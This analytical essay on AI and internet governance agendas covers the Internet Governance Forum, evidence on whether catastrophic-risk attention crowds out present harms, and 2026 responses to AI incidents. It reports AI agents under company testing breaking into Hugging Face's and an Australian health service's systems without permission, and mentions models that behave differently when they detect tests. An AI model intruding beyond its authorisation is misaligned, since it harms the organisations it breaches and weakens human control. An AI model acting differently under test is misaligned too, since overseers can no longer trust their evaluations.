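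The Athens programme, the ban on oversight and the American condition of 2014 all fit this argument, but Carr's theory can be made to fit almost any evidence. Governments' objections to the arrangement count as evidence that it serves American interests, and their acceptance counts as evidence that hegemony works. Kenya and Costa Rica, for example, refused to sign in Dubai, and they may have absorbed an American view of the internet or distrusted the ITU's plans for their own reasons. Bachrach and Baratz faced the same problem with nondecisions. Carr also finished her article before the contract ended, and her theory does not easily explain why Washington gave up the most visible part of an arrangement that protected American control.

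Milton Mueller, an American scholar who has followed ICANN since its creation, describes the end of the contract as "a seeming victory" for governance in which states are not in charge, and NETmundial as the movement's peak, in the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024). He thinks "multistakeholder" was always a public-relations compromise, because it blurred the difference between rule by states and rule by others. CircleID's *Why We Need to Discard the Word "Multistakeholder"* quotes him as arguing that internet institutions were unique because of "their break with sovereignty". Mueller sees keeping governments away from the root zone as the point of the arrangement, while Carr regards it as a loss, since governments are the only participants that represent whole populations.

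Much of their disagreement is therefore about who ought to govern, which evidence about agendas can't settle. They are closer on the facts. Both describe an arrangement that the United States designed to keep other governments from taking control, and the events of 2005 to 2016 support this account. The Forum widened the range of subjects under discussion but didn't change who had the power to decide.

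It is less clear whether the discussion made any difference. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, found that nobody had studied the Forum's impact empirically. Supporters tended to judge the Forum by how inclusive it was, and participants did not agree on what would count as an outcome. Hofmann also quotes Mueller's earlier observation that participants spent "countless hours" negotiating who belonged to which group. Ten years of public argument may have made the American role harder to defend by the time Snowden's documents appeared. But the documents alone would have been a serious embarrassment, and nobody can observe what Washington would have done without the Forum.

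ICANN also shows why access to a discussion is a poor measure of influence over its result. Hofmann counts at least fifteen steps in ICANN's most formal policymaking procedure, including several rounds of public comment. The board then decides, with advice from the staff, whom Hofmann calls an influential but informal filter. This filtering happens after the discussion, whereas the Forum's advisory group filters subjects beforehand.

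### A permanent forum

The Forum began with a five-year trial, and the General Assembly renewed it in 2010 and 2015. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the Assembly made it permanent on 17 December 2025, at the end of a twenty-year review of the summit. Governments adopted the review's outcome document by consensus, although Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records complaints about procedure and continuing tension between open participation and state sovereignty.

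That tension shows in how people read the result. DENIC's *UN General Assembly marks the end of the Internet Governance Year 2025*, from the body that runs Germany's .de domain, welcomed the recognition and strengthening of multistakeholder processes. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, reported that the same document advocates consolidating a multilateral, or government-led, approach. Both sides could support the wording because each read it in its own way, as with "loss and damage" in the climate talks.

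Because the Forum is now permanent, its supporters no longer need to win a renewal, and a government that dislikes a theme cannot threaten to let the whole meeting lapse. The UN Dialogue on AI, which also cannot make decisions, does not yet have this security to the same degree. According to ITU, the Assembly also asked UN agencies for a road map to avoid duplication between the summit's follow-up and the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the AI Dialogue. The road map could move subjects from one forum to the other, and the officials who draft it will have some say over which. Governments will next review the summit's results in 2035.

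## Does attention to catastrophic risk take attention away from present harms?

Critics of the AI summits think catastrophic risks have taken attention away from present harms, much as the four Singapore issues used up the last day of the Cancún trade conference and ministers never reached agriculture. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

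The critics are describing *crowding out*, in which more attention to one problem means less attention to another. This is harder to demonstrate than neglect. A summit declaration with one sentence on bias shows that governments neglected bias, but not that they would have written more about it if they had worried less about engineered pandemics.

The claim has three versions, which need different evidence. Warnings about catastrophe might make the public less concerned about present harms, take up institutions' time and space in their documents, or draw away money and experts. One version could be true and another false, because a person can worry about two things at once, while a two-day summit has a fixed number of hours.

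### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. The participants were American, except for half of those in May, who were British.

One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the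 impact would be.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
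| Size of the impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted for the number of tests because some results would otherwise look significant by chance. After this adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in February was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that fits the distraction claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051. When they asked the question again in June, with a larger sample, the change was small and in the opposite direction. Even people who had just read about extinction were more concerned about present harms.

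Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, though, so the experiments cannot show what months of coverage do. Participants could also raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, whereas an editor who gives more space to one has less for the other. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison shows the effect of adding stories about extinction to people's usual news, not of replacing stories about bias with them. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

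A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

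Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly, so the result does not divide neatly into present and future harms. The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Brussels think tank CFG. They wrote the messages and favour campaigns about jobs and children, so the finding suits their plans. But they also take extinction seriously and would presumably have been glad if warnings about it had worked.

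They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are weak evidence of what people think, but these results make crowding out less plausible, because the public never seems to have paid much attention to catastrophe. On the evidence from these two countries, the claim about public concern is probably wrong.

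### Institutions' time and texts

The public's worries do not decide what officials work on. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the most influential international meetings have overlooked documented harms. (Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.) They reviewed 167 papers and found 14 categories of risk and harm, which they grouped by effect on individuals, society or the natural world. They observed that the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process had concentrated on technical safety and possible catastrophe, creating what they called a "visibility gap". They also noted that the communities AI harms most have little say in how governments regulate it.

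The review is good evidence that researchers had documented the harms, but much weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe kept governments from discussing them, because a literature review cannot show what governments would otherwise have done. Its newest paper dates from October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit. Britain never held the summit on AI ethics that the House of Lords committee had suggested, but without the alarm about catastrophic risk in 2023, it might not have held any summit.

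A comparison of the same institutions before and after 2023 would be better evidence. It could cover the hours spent on each subject in their meetings, the topics of their funding calls, and the number of staff regulators assigned to discrimination cases and to frontier models. Nobody seems to have published one. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with possible catastrophes and one with AI's effects on society, but the meeting was new, so these sessions did not take time from an older programme on bias.

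In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, averaged 1.04. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67, human and societal risks 0.35, and economic risks 0.30.

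Crowding out would produce a pattern like this, but Franklin chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favours the risks of frontier AI. Some of the gap also comes from companies' own policies. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control but only 0.3 on both economic and societal risks. Franklin suggests a different explanation, that institutions write about risks they already have tools for. A laboratory can test a model for dangerous abilities, while a response to mass unemployment needs labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

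Other counts fit that explanation better than crowding out. MIT used a language model to classify about 1,000 governance documents, most of them from the US federal government. Security flaws, privacy and transparency were among the best-covered subjects, while environmental harm, concentration of power and the risks of many AI systems interacting were among the least covered. Privacy is a present harm, and some of the neglected subjects could become catastrophic. Coverage of the gravest risks is also thin. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that only 40 of the 123 federal documents that mention dangerous AI capabilities cover the subject well.

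All three counts measure attention at a single point in time, so they can't show whether one set of concerns is crowding out the other. Since 2023, the two have often risen and fallen together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both bias and dangerous models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned both bias and catastrophe, and the New Delhi Declaration mentioned neither. If one concern were displacing the other, we would expect them to move in opposite directions. This is not conclusive, since a government that wants faster innovation could reduce attention to both while they still compete for whatever is left. In the UN consultation, governments put capacity-building first, ahead of both concerns.

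Britain offers a clearer example of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers chose to use the institute's existing staff and budget for security problems. Whether present harms lost attention overall depends on whether other British regulators took up the work.

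Concern about catastrophic risk can crowd out attention to present harms within a single body, and sometimes has. But it remains unproven that this concern has reduced governments' total effort on present harms.

### Money and researchers

The records of a few large donors show no fall in grants for work on present harms when warnings about extinction became prominent. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These are only a few grants, and they don't show what happened after 2023.

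Donors who fear catastrophe spend much more than those who focus on present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $29 million to AI in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has directed $266 million to reducing risks from AI since 2018. But the largest of these funders had been working on catastrophic risk from AI for years before it became prominent. They chose it because they feared a disaster, so it seems unlikely that they would otherwise have paid for work on present harms, such as audits of welfare algorithms.

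Total philanthropic funding may also grow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets and forecasts how much could reach AI safety over the next decade. The amount depends on how easily donors can sell their assets, how quickly they give money away and which causes they choose. The forecast is very uncertain, but it is a reason not to treat philanthropy as a fixed sum.

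Government research budgets are closer to fixed, so the critics have a stronger point here. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that past funding calls, including OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, mainly sought technical work on alignment. A paper based on computer experiments can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder who counts papers will therefore tend to prefer research on models, even without any view about which risks matter most.

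The most complete count of research is Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. It classified papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and papers about harms to people and groups as ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
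| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics research nearly quadrupled and its share of all papers rose slightly. Ethics research could have grown faster if safety had attracted fewer new researchers, but this evidence suggests that safety research grew mostly at the expense of other machine-learning topics.

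In Silva's count, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Much of this work helps to make current products reliable, so not all of it should be counted as attention to catastrophic risk, although some of the researchers hope it will prevent a catastrophe.

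Silva, by contrast, concludes that the line between a "catastrophe" and a "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake, not how severe the harm is. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which assigned most research on social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that does not depend on the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem, even though several had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. This is good evidence that the label "safety" leaves out some victims, but it does not show that ethics researchers have lost funding.

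AI safety and AI ethics researchers are also fairly separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The most connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. However, the study sorted papers by keywords, and by the same method 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had worked in both fields, so the separation is less complete than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

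It also makes direct poaching less likely, since few people seem to have switched fields. The fields may still compete for students who have not yet chosen between them. Critics writing in *Scientific American* in 2023 complained that too many AI publications came from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. Whatever governments and philanthropists do, students will notice if companies hire mostly for one kind of research.

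The evidence does not show that concern about catastrophic risk has reduced the money or number of researchers devoted to present harms. But research on present harms may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, especially where public funders focused their calls for proposals on alignment.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the argument in interviews and opinion articles, where its steps are easy to miss. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated it as two premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that discussion of existential risk has the four effects listed below. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people from present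 harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022 | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, but many other people take part | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could |
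| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | The evidence points the other way | California's governor vetoed such a bill | In principle |

They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because the total amount of attention is not always fixed. They conclude that the claims are largely unsupported but accept that there may be some trade-offs.

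The argument as stated needs all four effects, so disproving one defeats it. A critic could still make a weaker argument, that a single effect is real and diverts attention. The best candidate is the effect of companies framing the debate. The obvious example is Sam Altman's Senate testimony on licensing, which he gave after OpenAI had lobbied for lighter European rules. Swoboda and colleagues don't discuss this case. It doesn't prove the critics right, because nobody has shown that the testimony made European lawmakers care less about existing models.

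Their evidence about politicians is also thin, resting mainly on California and on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked soon after the paper appeared. They defend the focus of the Bletchley summit by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison works for harms that stay within one country, such as a faulty welfare algorithm, but less well for the biases of chatbots that companies sell worldwide.

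Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. His affiliation is a reason to check their argument, and they set it out clearly enough for anyone to do so.

### The opposite complaint

People who fear catastrophe say their own subject gets crowded out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, finds six speakers who argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety, and only one who argued that speculative talk hides present harms. The first complaint was more common among these speakers, but the counts don't show which complaint is correct.

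The argument for attention to catastrophic risk is that present harms have victims who can sue, vote and speak to journalists, while a disaster that has not happened has none. Politicians therefore have little reason to spend money preparing for it, and once it happens it may be too late. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects to critics who want to push the subject "aside, or into the distant future". That objection has become stronger since 2023, because the Hugging Face breach in 2026 made it harder to call loss of control purely speculative.

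Some of the evidence already described supports this complaint as strongly as the other. Researchers published 28 conference papers in six years on the risks that worry these people most, though companies and government institutes also do such work without submitting it to conferences. Franklin found almost no provisions for monitoring models that might deceive their developers, or for coordinating governments in a crisis. At the Paris summit, governments let the work on thresholds for severe risks lapse.

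Concern about other harms can count against a safety law, as it did in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also worried about burdening the state's companies and losing ground to competitors. About a year later, in September 2025, he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The industry's interests probably explain the delay better than the deepfake bills do, since he could have signed all of the bills in 2024.

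Present harms did not replace safety at the summits, since bias dropped out of the declarations too. There is therefore good evidence that governments are neglecting the gravest risks, but only weak evidence that attention to present harms is the cause.

### Where the remedies overlap

If one measure reduces both kinds of risk, it matters less which one governments discuss. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely by magnifying or complicating other threats to humanity. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. The experts in the Delphi study also thought that several risks campaigners usually call present harms could be catastrophic.

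Some critics go further and say that fixing present failings would be enough. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, catastrophe would need human failings such as careless design, malicious use or weak regulation. We already have good reasons to correct those failings, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. A regulator who has thought only about biased hiring software might not think to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

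The most useful measures for addressing both catastrophic risk and present harms let people outside a company examine its systems. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability methods from safety research to audit models for bias, and using a single benchmark to test whether a model resists attacks and treats groups fairly. Reporting rules could also cover both a model that helped a criminal and one that wrongly refused people loans. Regulators would need many of the same engineers and the same legal right of access to investigate either case.

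Other remedies help with only present harms or only catastrophic risk. Removing toxic and biased material from training data may do little about a system that pursues goals of its own. Protecting a model's files from theft does nothing for a tenant whom a scoring program has wrongly rejected. A ministry with a small budget does have to choose between measures like these.

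## When does a place on the agenda lead to action?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the same forum since 2014 and still have not agreed on rules for them. By contrast, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, roughly two months after that summer's best-known breach. A place on the agenda is evidently a poor guide to whether or how soon governments will act.

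### Problems, proposals and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation of this unevenness in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. In his account, three things develop more or less separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as a new administration. A pressing problem or a political change can put a subject on the agenda, but a decision usually needs all three to come together. This happens only for short periods, which Kingdon called *policy windows*. Advocates with a proposal ready wait for a window and attach their proposal to whatever problem has just become prominent.

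A focusing event can open a window, but Kingdon thought it seldom carries a subject far alone and mostly strengthens a worry people already had. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared several kinds of disaster and found that much depends on who is ready to use the event. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers was pressing for safer buildings to withstand earthquakes, while hurricanes had no group as well organised. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to a federal law within about 17 months, but Congress had been arguing over versions of that law for more than a decade.

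On a rival view, agendas have much less effect. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states and have little independent effect on what states do. Governments usually keep their agreements, but *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) cautions that this may not show that the agreements worked, because many require little more than the parties would have done anyway.

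The two views are hard to separate because powerful states often choose the subjects too. The most useful evidence is a result that no powerful government or company had already planned. Three cases from AI governance provide some of this evidence. One started with an event, another started with a summit programme, and in the third, governments kept talking for 13 years.

### The Security Council hears about loss of control

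In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face and an Australian government health statistics service.

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that September. The presidency rotates monthly, so it was partly luck that France had it while ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. France used it to convene a briefing on 23 September, which its foreign minister chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI more generally since 2023.

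France had to show that the subject belonged in the Council, which is responsible for international peace. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The summer's breaches had drawn attention to the subject, but they were about control, and France based its case on misuse.

The invited speakers had proposals ready, as Kingdon would expect. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The fourth speaker headed Hugging Face. Three of the four ran companies,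 and one of those companies had built the agents that broke into another's systems. None of the speakers came from a group that campaigns on present harms.

Governments' replies differed widely. Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Shang and Tan report that France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, while Russia thought each state should decide on its own controls. The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution. A briefing avoids the veto because the Council does not need to adopt a text, but it also gives nobody a task.

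### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The White House released a fact sheet on the summit on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page statement the next day. The two governments had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting of the dialogue in November.

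The United States and China described the agreement in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term, "AI". Because the Trump administration uses the new name for all AI, an "SI incident" might mean a failure of any AI system or only of the most advanced ones.

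The public terms also do not specify which incidents would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chinese commentators raised similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that negotiators had run short of time and left the specifics for November. It wanted the two sides to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each must report it, and what happens if one does not.

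Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they talked for about an hour in their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is less certain that the AI dialogue took place. On 17 November neither government had announced a date for it, and a week later a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about military AI when he listed the trip's achievements on television, but neither government appears to have published any results from a separate session. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

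### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

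The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by looking at how a company works but cannot say whether it has passed without the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, it is also unclear what would happen to a company that failed.

No international forum put the accord on its agenda. All six companies are American, and a president who rejects global governance of AI could deal with them directly. This supports the rival view, since the government with the most power over leading developers acted outside the international talks.

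### Did the breaches cause these steps?

Much of the September agreement was already in preparation. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue (Asia Times, 2026). The accord also had a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023, without any comparable breach.

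Asia Times also reports an explanation unrelated to the breaches. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. That account is flattering to Beijing, but the two governments did have reasons to meet other than the breaches.

The breaches probably did influence the content, since a general dialogue on AI need not include an alert channel for failures of particular models. Bessent announced the channel before the leaders met, and Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he named runaway agents among the main risks it should address.

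France is the clearest sign that events changed an agenda. Its foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on loss of control nineteen months after France's summit left the subject out of its final statement. Scientific evidence had also accumulated since the summit, so the breaches may not be the whole reason. Still, France had shown little interest in the subject when it had full control of a summit programme.

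If a worse status quo makes governments accept more, the breaches should have made an agreement easier to reach. They may have, but governments accepted only modest terms. Perhaps the breaches did not make the absence of rules look bad enough to the United States, which could pressure the companies itself.

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl led to a firmer result. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a state to notify any country that might be affected and lists the information it must provide. Here too the proposal was ready, since the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

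In June, an OpenAI model acting as an agent got into the Australian government's health statistics service, and Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it. A rule like the one adopted after Chernobyl would have covered Australia, provided the American government had known about the breach.

### Sixteen companies and a deadline

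Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. No accident had prompted the commitments. Each company promised that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework would explain how the company assessed its models, at what level a risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

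METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks companies have published. The list shows the following pattern among the original 16.

| When the company first published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Naver | 1 |
| First ten days of February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) | 6 |
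| Nothing listed by the Paris summit | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Ten of the 16 therefore met the deadline, or nine without xAI's draft. The argument made by Downs and his colleagues applies to the first row. The three companies best known for work on catastrophic risk had adopted frameworks before they promised to, so their compliance is no evidence that the promise changed anything. But six companies published within days of the deadline, timing that is hard to explain without the summit. Some of them might have written a framework later anyway, because the EU was drafting a code of practice that would call for one.

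Most of the companies delivered something by the deadline, but the ministers let their plan for severe-risk thresholds lapse. Anyone could check whether Meta had published a framework, whereas no single government was responsible for the ministers' proposals. The companies also had an easier task, since each could write its own thresholds without persuading anyone else to accept them.

Outside reviewers have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Almost no companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development,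 although the commitments had centred on thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on their whole approach to safety. The best grade that winter was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta got a D. Both reviews come from organisations that want stricter rules, and a company could reasonably dispute the criteria. Neither review shows how careful the companies would have been without the commitments.

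Companies can also change their frameworks after the summit is over. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A few months later, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with too little information about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its promises. Critics could cite the commitments, but no one was responsible for deciding whether Google had broken them.

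Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. The law that California's governor signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks and to follow them, and the EU's code of practice asks for something similar. The non-binding Seoul text seems to have mattered because later rules built on it. The idea also had other sources. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit, and California had debated a stricter bill while the companies were still writing theirs.

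### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons quickly won a place on the agenda. In November 2013, a year after Human Rights Watch took up the cause, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps, agreed to hold talks on the subject. The French ambassador who chaired the meeting had proposed the mandate for the talks.

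Governments met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the experts to work out the elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind it would be.

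The convention works by consensus, so Russia, the United States and India, which all resisted binding rules at various times, could each block negotiations. The General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2023 it passed a resolution expressing concern about these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it passed a resolution for further consultations by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Most governments wanted the subject discussed, but their votes in the Assembly could not change what happened under the convention.

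A focusing event in 2021 did not break the deadlock. UN experts on Libya reported that forces there had hunted retreating fighters with drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers around the world presented this as perhaps the first attack by an autonomous weapon. The conference still failed to agree on negotiations that December.

The forum has sometimes moved faster. In 1995 the United States dropped its opposition to a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and governments used the same convention to adopt one before armies had put the weapons into general use. In 2006 the convention's members would not negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to meet elsewhere, and they adopted a treaty in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. The rival view explains these differences well, because consensus talks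 moved when the major military powers had little to lose, and otherwise supporters had to accept a treaty without them or keep waiting.

Supporters of the long talks could answer that governments needed the time. Few had a position on autonomous weapons in 2013, and many now agree on prohibiting those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Campaigners reply that the technology advanced during the talks. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with the operator, and an army that depends on such weapons has more reason to resist limits than it had when they were hypothetical.

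On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up the text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Governments left open whether the result will be legally binding, which was the most contested question of the 13 years.

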